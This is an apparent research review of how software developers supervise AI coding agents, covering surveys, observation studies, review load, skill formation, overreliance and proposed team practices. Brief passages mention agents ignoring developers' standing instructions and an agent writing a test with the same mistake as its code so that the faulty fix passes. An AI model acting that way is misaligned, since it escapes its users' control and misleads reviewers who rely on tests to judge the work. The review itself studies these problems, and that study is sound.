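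## What does supervising agents involve, and who likes it?

Developers who use agents, whether willingly or because the rest of the team does, spend part of the day supervising them. Vella and Blincoe call this supervisory engineering work and divide it into directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. The category emerged from their survey, and they compare it with older research on automation, in which Sheridan and Verplank used "supervisory control" for the work of directing undersea machines that acted on their own between commands. The operator of such a machine usually knows what state it should end up in, whereas a developer has to judge each new piece of generated code on its own terms.

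### From the first prompt to the merge

Two groups of researchers studied this work in the second half of 2025. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 regular users of agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99.

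The developer first has to specify the task. A human colleague can often infer what a request leaves out, but agents tend to guess badly. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent writes code for exactly that trip, while the developer wanted a general program that lets users set how long they stop. To prevent such misunderstandings, many developers draft a plan with the agent and break it into small pieces. Two of the developers Huang and colleagues watched had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once.

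Developers also set limits before the agent starts. One interviewee kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly improved a file of standing instructions about the project and called it "the most important asset". Others used the default settings. Several felt they had little control either way, since agents sometimes ignore their instructions.

Developers can follow an agent's actions and written reasoning while it works, but the interviewees seldom did. They glanced at the screen, or took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Most had given the agent small tasks, which left little to watch. One interviewee found it useless to redirect the agent when a run went wrong, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Four of Huang and colleagues' 13 developers did monitor the agent's reasoning, but a researcher was watching them and asking questions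 at the time, which would make most people more attentive.

The interviewees talked most about inspecting the result. One read and approved every line, because colleagues in meetings would rely on him to know exactly how the code worked. Others took shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
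- They skimmed the changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Relying on tests as a shortcut can fail badly if the agent writes the tests too. Suppose the library's agent is wrong about when the clocks change. It may write a faulty fix for the reminder emails and a test with the same mistake, and the test will pass. Reading every line isn't always a safeguard either. One interviewee released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing all of the code and thinking it "looked legit".

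Developers now use AI to review code as well. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents had used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. 89% also checked whether AI comments on pull requests were valid, so a developer may end up supervising both the agent that wrote the code and the one that reviewed it.

If the agent's code is wrong, the developer can either edit it by hand or ask the agent to correct it. Among the developers Huang and colleagues watched, nine reviewed every change. Five of them asked the agent for corrections, and four made the corrections themselves. Asking takes less typing, but the agent may also change other things, so the developer has to review everything again. Editing by hand requires understanding code the developer didn't write. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who, for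 that reason, spent a long time on a change about as small as adjusting a font size.

The developer who accepts a change is responsible for it. A respondent to Vella and Blincoe's survey did not trust an answer from AI enough "to hang my reputation on it" and always looked for confirmation elsewhere. Vella and Blincoe quote Bainbridge, an earlier automation researcher, who described jobs that consist only of monitoring as "very boring but very responsible", but they think supervising a coding AI is more active. The interviews and observations mostly support this view, because developers put their effort into planning, inspecting and correcting, and spent little time just watching.

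### Less time writing, little saved on checking

Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional software engineers who were using AI coding tools, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people completed both rounds. In the second round, which had 101 respondents, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and 2% said they spent more.

Those who answered both times gave these average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5:

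| Rating | October 2024 | April 2025 | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 | No |
| Time spent testing | 2.52 | 2.77 | No |
| Time spent reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 | No |
| Effect of AI on speed of feedback | 3.73 | 3.95 | Yes |
| Effect of AI on cognitive load | 3.74 | 3.60 | No |
| Effect of AI on flow | 3.54 | 3.36 | No |

For the activities, 3 means a person spends about the same amount of time on the activity with AI as without it, and a lower number means less time with AI. For the effects, 3 means AI makes no difference, and a higher number means it makes things better. A higher rating for cognitive load therefore means the work takes *less* mental effort.

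The balance of ratings shifted significantly toward checking activities, although no single activity changed significantly. Vella and Blincoe subtracted the average rating for three creating activities (designing, writing and restructuring code) from the average for three checking activities (reviewing, testing and debugging). The difference grew from 0.26 to 0.53. If nothing had really changed, a shift this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies.

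In April 2025, AI had saved these developers a fair amount of time on creating code and almost none on checking it. The creating activities averaged 2.40, and the checking activities averaged 2.92, just under "about the same". So the shift doesn't mean that developers were spending more and more time on checking.

Although 69% of respondents said they spent less time overall on the six activities, it's unclear where the saved time went. Vella and Blincoe suggest that much of it went into supervision that people don't recognize as any of the six. Writing a prompt is not quite design, and deciding whether to accept a suggestion doesn't feel like code review. Respondents' written answers support this. One described the work as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way". But the questionnaire had no item for supervision and nobody recorded hours, so some of the time may have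 gone into extra features or longer meetings.

### More productive, less absorbed

In both rounds, 84% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. But the average ratings for flow and cognitive load slipped, and the share of people who said AI made their flow, cognitive load or feedback worse rose from 14% to 27%. Vella and Blincoe call this the "productivity-experience paradox", because earlier research had found that developers who have a better experience of their work tend to be more productive.

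A developer who prompts, waits and judges the answer keeps interrupting her concentration but still gets the code sooner than if she had typed it, so her productivity can rise while her flow suffers. "This does break the flow, but still speeds up the overall process," one respondent wrote. People may also have changed how they judge their productivity. In October, the developers who felt most productive tended to be those who rated AI's effect on flow most highly (a correlation of 0.49). By April that correlation had dropped to 0.20, and the speed of feedback had become the better predictor. METR's first trial also showed that developers can feel faster while being slower. If that happened here, there would be less of a paradox to explain.

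The evidence that the experience got worse is modest. In April, the average respondent still said that AI improved flow and reduced mental effort, but by less than in October. Neither change was statistically significant. The rise from 14% to 27% amounts to about 12 people, and one low rating out of three was enough to put someone in that group. While 35% of respondents rated flow lower the second time, 27% rated it higher. However, people who had become disillusioned with AI may have skipped the second questionnaire, which would make the decline look smaller than it was.

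The data also predate today's agents. In April 2025, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT were the most popular tools, each used by 58% of respondents, while 29% used Cursor. Most of these developers were therefore supervising suggestions and chat answers. An agent that works alone for an hour may interrupt a developer less often than dozens of small suggestions, but it gives her a much bigger change to understand, and she may have started two other agents in the meantime.

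### Developers who enjoy working with agents

Huang and colleagues found much more enthusiasm. They asked 99 survey respondents, who averaged almost 13 years of professional experience, how much they enjoyed developing software with agents compared with working without them. The average rating was 5.11 on a scale from 1 (extremely displeased) to 6 (extremely pleased). The 13 developers they watched were also positive.

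The paper's title refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting the AI and more or less forgetting about the code. None of the 13 did this. The nine who reviewed every change were all working in areas they knew well. Three others were working in unfamiliar areas and let the agent decide more of the implementation, but they tested the program closely, and two of them refused to let the agent install additional packages. The last one wrote the code himself and had the agent explain the existing program to him. Survey respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time.

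Some of those who enjoyed it were glad to be rid of boilerplate, and others liked having something to talk a problem through with. One respondent on disability wrote that agents let them code again after a career of more than 25 years. Another said the work was like driving a Formula 1 car, but also a lot like sitting in a traffic jam.

But the question was about developing software with agents, which includes getting the finished program. A respondent who loves having the program but only tolerates the reviewing might answer 6. Huang and colleagues did not ask separately about specifying, inspecting or correcting, so we can't tell from the 5.11 how many people like supervision itself.

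### Why the two surveys differ

The findings differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Vella and Blincoe asked about concentration and mental effort, while Huang and colleagues asked about enjoyment, and a developer can have more fun while concentrating less. The engineer at Anthropic who gave up his "zen flow state" because he got so much more done would fit both sets of results.

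How the participants were selected surely matters too. Huang and colleagues emailed 4,141 people who had contributed to, bookmarked or copied AI-related projects on GitHub, including Cursor and Claude Code. Only 6% responded, and the researchers acknowledge deliberately seeking people who were positive about AI. Vella and Blincoe recruited through professional networks and companies, and required only that people currently use the tools.

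Their data allow a rough estimate of how much enthusiasm for AI affects flow ratings. An average of 5.11 out of 6 corresponds to about 4.3 on a five-point scale. In April 2025 the correlation between attitude to the tools and the flow rating was only 0.26. A group whose attitude was a full standard deviation more positive would therefore be expected to rate flow at about

3.36 + 0.26 × 1.01 ≈ 3.6

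where 1.01 is the standard deviation of the flow ratings. So if Huang and colleagues had asked their enthusiasts about flow, the answer might well have been closer to 3.6 than to 4.3. Enjoyment probably depends on attitude much more than flow does.

Selection can't easily account for the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues watched, because these people had adopted AI to meet workplace requirements. (They did come almost entirely through the researchers' own networks, and each received a $100 gift card.)

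The tools had also improved by autumn 2025, when agents could make and test changes across a whole program. Better tools should make the work more enjoyable by leaving fewer wrong answers to clean up, but they don't seem to have restored flow. In mid-2026, with far better agents available, Mali and colleagues' respondents still rated deep focus much lower with AI than without it.

Huang and colleagues favour control as the explanation. Their developers chose what to delegate, could reject anything, and had the expertise to tell when the agent was wrong, which fits the needs for autonomy and competence in self-determination theory. This explanation may be right, but all 13 developers kept some control, so the study could not compare them with developers who had none. Vella and Blincoe did not measure control or ask whether employers had rules about AI. Differences in question and sample probably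 explain most of the gap between the two studies, and the effect of control remains a plausible guess.

### Who has watched this work for longer?

Both surveys rely on what people say about their work, and the observed sessions lasted less than an hour. An ethnographer would spend weeks or months in one workplace, watching people and talking to them as they worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues write that there is little research on how people oversee agents in real settings, and Huang and colleagues describe human studies of agentic coding as "emerging but sparse". Cassee and colleagues followed developers for a whole semester, but those developers were students who had no customers.

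A longer study could show what interviews are likely to miss. A developer who reads every line while a researcher watches may approve a large change without reading it when a deadline is close. Someone who finds directing agents exciting in the first month may be bored by the tenth, or the other way round.

### How much supervision agents still need

In Stack Overflow's poll of 1,100 people in late April 2026, 59% used agents at work. About 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system, and 69% used a single agent in their current work. Stack Overflow does not make clear whether the 63% includes people who don't use agents at all. If it does, and all of them answered "never", only

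(63 − 41) / 59 ≈ 37%

of the actual users kept their agents off autopilot. The poll is good evidence that supervision is common, but weaker evidence that most users insist on it.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026, when AI wrote most of its production code, that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). "Steer or contribute" could cover anything from one sentence of instructions to half the code. The other 12% of changes may also have had human attention, because The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers at Google review the AI-generated code, and a review may not count as steering.

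A Google demonstration suggests what supervision involves when an agent runs alone. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes leaving the model for 11 hours to find ways to speed up one of Google's own open-source projects, which has nearly 17,000 tests. The model proposed six optimizations. The developers released two, one of which helped cut the time needed to prepare a long session by about 40%. They rejected the other four, even though Google was advertising the model and had little reason to publish a bad run. Nobody needed to watch the agent work, so for these developers supervision meant carefully preparing prompts and rule files, then judging the proposed code in the morning.

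### Reviewing twice as much

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* provides the most detailed record of what happens to checking when output grows. The study, by He, Agarwal and colleagues, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in ten months.

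The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
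| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate how much code went through without a human reviewer. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and there were about three times as many pull requests, so their number grew roughly ninefold:

(0.32 × 3.1) / 0.11 ≈ 9

People were still reviewing pull requests. By the same arithmetic, the number of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer rose by about two thirds. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, and gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before. The records don't show how carefully, if at all, reviewers read the code before giving those approvals.

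The share of pull requests that were later reverted, or undone, fell slightly. Reverts are one possible sign of bad code. The number of reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times the earlier level, but the total number of pull requests per developer rose faster, to about 1.8 times. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. It is weaker evidence that the code was as good as before, because a team reverts a change only when somebody notices a serious problem, and fewer people were now reading the code. Counting reverts also misses code that works now but will be hard to change later. He and colleagues measured output and did not ask about satisfaction, so their data don't show what the reviewers thought of having twice as much to review.

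Human review seems to have become less common elsewhere too, though unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without visible signs of AI had a formal review by a human other than the author. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it comes mainly from a small number of very prolific people. Among contributors whom the researchers class as "fleet operators", the review rate was only about 50% at the start of 2024, before agents were in use, and later dropped below 30%. So some of the people who now merge the most unreviewed code were already merging code without review when they wrote it by hand.

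## Who ends up supervising agents, and do their motives affect how well they check?

Some developers come to supervise agents because they are the most experienced people on a project, and others because they like directing agents. People who have never written code for a living now supervise agents too, since an agent lets them make software without a developer. The quality of checking seems to depend partly on the person, because the fleet operators merged plenty of unreviewed code even before they had agents.

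Often nobody chooses a supervisor, and the developer who started the agent is the only person who checks its work. In the public GitHub projects analyzed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), this was true of 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable share for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

### Experienced developers get the reviewing

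In open-source projects, anyone can propose a change, but only trusted contributors can merge it. If AI helps newcomers write more code, the extra reviewing falls on people who mostly earned that trust by coding.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked for this effect in projects owned by Microsoft. When GitHub previewed Copilot in June 2021, it officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared 1,186 contributors who worked in those languages with 513 who worked in others, such as C and Java, from July 2020 to July 2022. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. If reviews had risen by 10% in the supported languages and by 4% in the others, they would attribute a rise of about 6% to Copilot.

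After the preview, core contributors (the quarter who had made the most commits before it) made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more follow-up commits after submission, which suggests that the submitted code was slightly worse.

The extra reviewing is unlikely to explain the whole drop in coding. Xu and colleagues estimate that each core contributor did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits, so each extra review would have had to displace about 16 commits.

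Part of the drop may come from how the researchers formed the groups. People picked for being unusually active tend to be less active later, and the least active tend to become more active, even if nothing else changes. Comparing core contributors only with equally active people in the other languages would remove this effect, but it is unclear from the paper's equations whether the researchers did this. The rise in reviews is harder to explain this way because it goes in the opposite direction. In the main analysis, though, the rise is statistically significant only at a looser threshold than researchers normally use.

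The study covers an early code completion tool, and the researchers could not see which contributors used it. Agents write far more code than that tool did, so the pressure on senior reviewers has probably grown.

This route leaves supervision to people who would often rather do something else. Xu and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which open-source contributors wanted to spend less time on maintenance, though they recognized it was important.

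### People who take to directing agents

Some developers choose to supervise agents, but nobody seems to have measured how much they liked this kind of work beforehand. Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026) conclude in *More Than Productivity?* that agents move developers from carrying out decisions towards making them. Developers who already wanted to make the decisions may delegate the most.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago has the largest dataset on who does well with agents. It covers 86,665 developers at 1,000 organizations that used Cursor, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Developers accepted the agent's code 6% more often for every 6.6 years of work experience. But with code completion, less experienced developers accepted more of the suggestions.

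Sarkar's explanation is that code completion helps people who are already typing, while an agent needs a good description of the task, which experienced developers are better at giving. Experienced developers were also somewhat more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and people who planned first accepted more of the agent's output. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) quotes Sarkar suggesting that the work may be moving from typing code to "instructing and evaluating agents".

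But a high acceptance rate doesn't show that someone evaluates well. If a newer developer accepts 50 of an agent's 100 changes and an experienced colleague accepts 53, the extra three could be good code that resulted from clearer instructions, or faults that the colleague missed. Organizations did not revert significantly more code in the six months after the agent became Cursor's default, which is mildly reassuring, but that comparison involved only 24 organizations with access to Cursor and eight without.

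Developers also supervise differently once they have used an agent for a while. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes records from Claude Code, which at that time asked for approval before each action unless the user turned this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is everything the agent does between starting work and stopping.)

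Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but some of the interruptions may replace refusals, since users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by rejecting a step. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

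The people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it. If developers who hate giving up control quit after 30 sessions, the average experienced user will look more relaxed even if nobody has changed. The figures may partly reflect this self-selection, but the records don't include what people enjoy.

### People who never coded for a living

A librarian could now ask an agent herself to fix reminder emails that go out late. She knows when borrowers should get them and would think to check the day the clocks change. She probably wouldn't notice that the fix adds an hour in a place where the next change to the program will add it again.

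Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how well such people do, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript, inferred the person's occupation where it could, and judged whether the session had succeeded. A "verified" success also needed evidence such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Among sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software-related occupations and 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than the software group.

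Knowing the subject made more difference than having a software job. Claude also rated how much each person seemed to know about the task. An accountant who has never used Python, but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce and spots the case it gets wrong, counts as an expert. Novices had a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for the others.

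The typical user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This division suits people who can judge a result but not the code behind it.

These figures measure whether sessions end well, not whether anyone checked the code. A person who can't read code may confirm that it works because the screen looks right. Anthropic points out that managers may also score well because they are more likely to say when they have got what they asked for. Sarkar's data is similarly ambiguous. Designers accepted agents' code 14% more often than engineers did, perhaps because they asked for easier things or because they were less able to see what was wrong.

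Supervising agents also takes specific knowledge that neither a coding career nor expertise in a subject guarantees. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 others build an application. They describe a "competence paradox" in which companies market AI tools as making expertise matter less, but people benefit more from the tools if they have learned how to run them. This knowledge matters, for example, in the standing instruction files that agents read at the start of a session. Latif and colleagues cite an analysis of 238 such files, more than 99% of which had at least one recognizable flaw. The files averaged 10.5 flaws each, and flaws present early on seldom got fixed.

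People who come to supervise agents by this route presumably have little attachment to writing code, since they never did it for a living. They are probably motivated mainly by leverage, although nobody has asked them.

### Where the next supervisors will come from

Most people who can judge an agent's code today learned to do so by writing their own. Employers have been hiring fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI, so fewer people will learn that way.

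The effect on the supply of supervisors would be slow. Suppose an industry hires 100 beginners a year, who need five years to become good reviewers and then stay for 25. In the long run, it has

100 × 25 = 2,500

good reviewers. If it permanently cuts hiring to 80 a year, nothing changes for five years. After that, 80 new reviewers arrive each year and 100 retire. Ten years after the cut there are 2,400, or 4% fewer, and it takes 30 years for the number to settle at 2,000. An employer who cuts junior posts now will therefore see almost no harm for a decade, and by then it will be too late to train replacements quickly. Other companies will also bear part of the cost, because developers change jobs.

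The automation researcher Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The first people to monitor an automated plant had previously run it by hand. She warned that automated plants relied on those people's skills and that later operators could not be expected to have them.

The beginners companies still hire may also learn less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. Most of the programmers had at least four years' experience, but none had used Trio. A random half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they understood the ideas behind the library, could read code and could find errors.

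The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. (The paper reports this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.) The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so if the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person who worked without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about one trial in a hundred. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

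The largest gap was in debugging questions. People without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them themselves, which is probably how they learned. This is worrying for the supply of supervisors, who need to notice when code is wrong. Those without AI also scored higher on average at every level of experience, so senior developers may be affected too when they supervise code in an unfamiliar library.

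How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| What AI users did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
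| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant. The seven who asked only about concepts may have been more curious to begin with, and might have scored well however they used it. These choices are also the trial's closest evidence about motives. Everyone was told to work as fast as possible for a flat $150, so there was no reward for learning. Half of these AI users still did things that helped them learn, but Shen and Tamkin didn't ask why.

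The participants used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an old model, and spent about half an hour learning something new. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which require even less thought from the user. But a beginner who works with agents for a year may see far more code than one who writes everything by hand, and a half-hour study can't measure what she learns from that. Other evidence is weak. In the logic-puzzle experiment *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), scores rose by 1.95 for people without AI and by 1.32 for people who could get AI help cheaply, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

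### Two arguments about motive

If these routes bring in people with different motives, some may check better than others. A developer who loves writing code has usually read a lot of it and cares about faults that users never see, such as a function that duplicates one already in the program. At Microsoft, developers who identified with a task were also more reluctant to let AI act without their approval. So a developer who loves coding should catch more faults. But reviewing was seldom the part of the job she loved, and she may get tired of reading code that nobody wrote with care, start skimming, or leave for a job with more coding in it.

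A developer who wants to get things built has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Each approved change brings him closer to something he wants, so he may still be interested in reviewing after the fiftieth. But he could use that time to start another feature, and a change that appears to work gives him what he wanted, so he may check it less carefully.

Both arguments concern what a reviewer gets from reading a little longer. Let *q* be the chance that another ten minutes will uncover a fault, *L* what catching it is worth to her, and *c* what the ten minutes cost her in boredom and in other things she could be doing. She keeps reading if

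*qL* > *c*

The craft motive raises *L*, because more kinds of fault bother her, but it may also raise *c*. The leverage motive raises *c*, because she has other uses for her time, and raises *L* only for faults that would spoil the result. For someone who works mainly for the pay, *L* depends on whether the employer notices and rewards good reviews. So we can't tell from theory alone which motive leads to better checking.

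Motives could matter less than how good the agents are. Suppose, using invented figures, that a craft-minded reviewer values catching a fault at $200 and ten minutes of her time at $10, while a leverage-minded reviewer values them at $100 and $8. If ten more minutes of reading have a 10% chance of finding a fault, she expects to gain $20 and he expects to gain $10, so both keep reading. If agents improve and the chance falls to 4%, the expected gains fall to $8 and $4, and both stop. If the fault would cost their employer $1,000, those ten minutes would still have been worth $40 to the employer.

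No published study seems to have measured developers' motives and then counted the faults they catch and miss. The closest work is by Agarwal and colleagues, who gathered 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and had language models label a sample of 3,100. From the labels, they built a theory of how practitioners think the parts of code review affect one another. In this theory, heavy review loads and code that is hard to understand make people less motivated to review. That would support the worry about craft-minded developers, but the theory summarizes what people argue online, and many of those people are early adopters or have something to sell. The researchers present it as claims for others to test, the central one being that AI can make review better or worse, depending on a team's expertise and how it organizes the work.

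### What research on overreliance suggests

Psychologists and computer scientists use "overreliance" to mean following an AI when it is wrong. Their research on it gives some indirect evidence about which developers might do this.

Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching for rare faults. Laboratory studies had found that even motivated people can't closely watch a screen for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. If the same applies to reviewing, developers' attention would soon lapse even if they love code or want the feature. Reviewing a pull request is more active than watching a quiet control panel, but the two jobs become more alike as agents make fewer mistakes.

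Some people enjoy effortful thinking more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had about 200 people make decisions about food with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, or had to wait for the suggestion to appear. These measures reduced overreliance on the AI more than showing its reasons did, and people with a high need for cognition benefited most. Participants tended to dislike the versions that helped them most.

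Need for cognition probably varies among developers with the same motive, and it might predict careful checking better than any of the motives do. Many developers who love the craft of coding also love hard problems, but Orchard likes puzzles too and is happy for them to be about arranging systems. Someone can also love the rhythm of writing tidy code without wanting to think hard about code a stranger wrote.

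Confidence may also affect how well people check agents' work. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in office work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. An experienced developer who loves code and distrusts agents would therefore probably think more critically than an enthusiast who can't write the code himself. But participants described their own thinking, and they may have rightly trusted the AI on easy tasks that required little thought.

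In programming, trust also seems to affect what reviewers look for. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as AI-written. Participants who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors in the labelled code but more problems with quality and consistency, while those who trusted it less expected more logical errors. Participants mostly worked through the files in a similar way. If developers who value AI for the leverage it gives them also trust it more, they may look for problems with quality and consistency, which people expect craft lovers to care about, and miss logical errors.

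Reviewers may also be letting untidy code through without minding. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found nearly twice as much redundancy in agents' pull requests as in people's, but reviewers' comments on the agents' work were more often neutral or positive than their comments on people's. The researchers suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. But comments are only a rough measure of vigilance, because a reviewer can be polite about code she rejects.

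Latif and colleagues found that developers who read AI-generated code carefully were less inclined to trust it over their own judgement and had accepted fewer bugs. People's understanding of the code depended on whether they had written it or it followed their team's conventions, not on their seniority. This suggests that senior developers may not understand everything they review, and that a craft lover's advantage may not carry over well to code that an agent wrote in an unfamiliar style. The data can't show how much careful reading helps, because respondents were describing their own behaviour and all but one of the 116 had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

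Researchers disagree about whether reviewers grow careless over time. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. The opposite happened at the company that doubled its output. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' work and commented less over the months. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for the same habituation in the wording of reviewers' comments and found no change in the usual signs of a useful comment. Reviewers could be writing fewer comments of the same quality, or the studies may differ because they covered different projects.

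Habit is easier to suspect when people approve single actions, but a high approval rate isn't enough to show it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and suggests that reviewing them can become habitual. If 99% of requests were safe and useful, though, someone who approved 97% would be slightly too strict. To measure carelessness, we would need to know what share of harmful requests people approve.

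So far, there is better evidence that how well developers check agents' work depends on how well they know the code, how much they trust the agent and how much they have to review than on their motives. Motives could still affect all of these, since people who love code learn more about it and people who want results may trust agents sooner. Nor can we assume that developers who feel responsible for a task will check it carefully, because developers at Microsoft used AI more for the tasks they felt accountable for.

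### What teams could do

Most of the practices that follow from this evidence are only proposals.

Rotating reviewers is a proposal that seems not to have been tested with agents' code. It would limit how long one person has to concentrate and relieve core developers of some of the load that Xu and colleagues describe. However, some changes would go to reviewers who know the affected code less well. Shared conventions should help those reviewers, if Latif and colleagues are right that developers can understand code they didn't write when it follows their team's habits.

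Another proposal is to **keep writing some code by hand**. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Shen and Tamkin's trial supports the idea for people who are learning something new, but it did not test whether an hour of coding a day keeps an expert's skills fresh, or how much practice is enough. Developers with a strong craft motive would also enjoy this work. Teams would have to decide which code to write by hand, and could start with code that juniors need to understand.

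**Crediting review** has support from developers but has not been tested. Participants in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* wanted their organizations to give review more resources and reward it, and feared that pressure to produce would make reviews shallower. Credit would give reviewers more reason to catch faults, which should matter most to people who work mainly for the pay. But if an employer counts reviews, developers will do more of them, including quick approvals, just as Amazon's leaderboard led employees to use more tokens. The researchers recommend using several measures of code and review quality instead of a single count.

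Another proposal is **making the author show their work**. Level Up's participants ranked a check before the human review highest, which could remove simple problems and help authors understand what they are submitting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists things an author could attach to an agent's pull request, such as a record of the code's origin, validation logs, and the reasons for its design. The researchers call for studies of which of these actions improve review.

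**Deciding before looking** has worked in an experiment, though not one on software development. Buçinca and colleagues had people choose before they saw the AI's suggestion. Similarly, a reviewer could spend two minutes sketching how she would fix the reminder emails before she opens the agent's version. If she plans to store the library's time zone and sees that the agent has added an hour in March, she will at least wonder why. Judging by that experiment, many developers will find sketching first annoying, and those who most enjoy thinking will benefit most.

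**Dropping step-by-step approvals** has had the most direct test, though Anthropic, which ran it, sells the product. Anthropic reports that letting its agent continue without approvals matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tried. Business customers who use this mode also open about 25% more pull requests, so developers may need the attention they save on approving commands to read more code.
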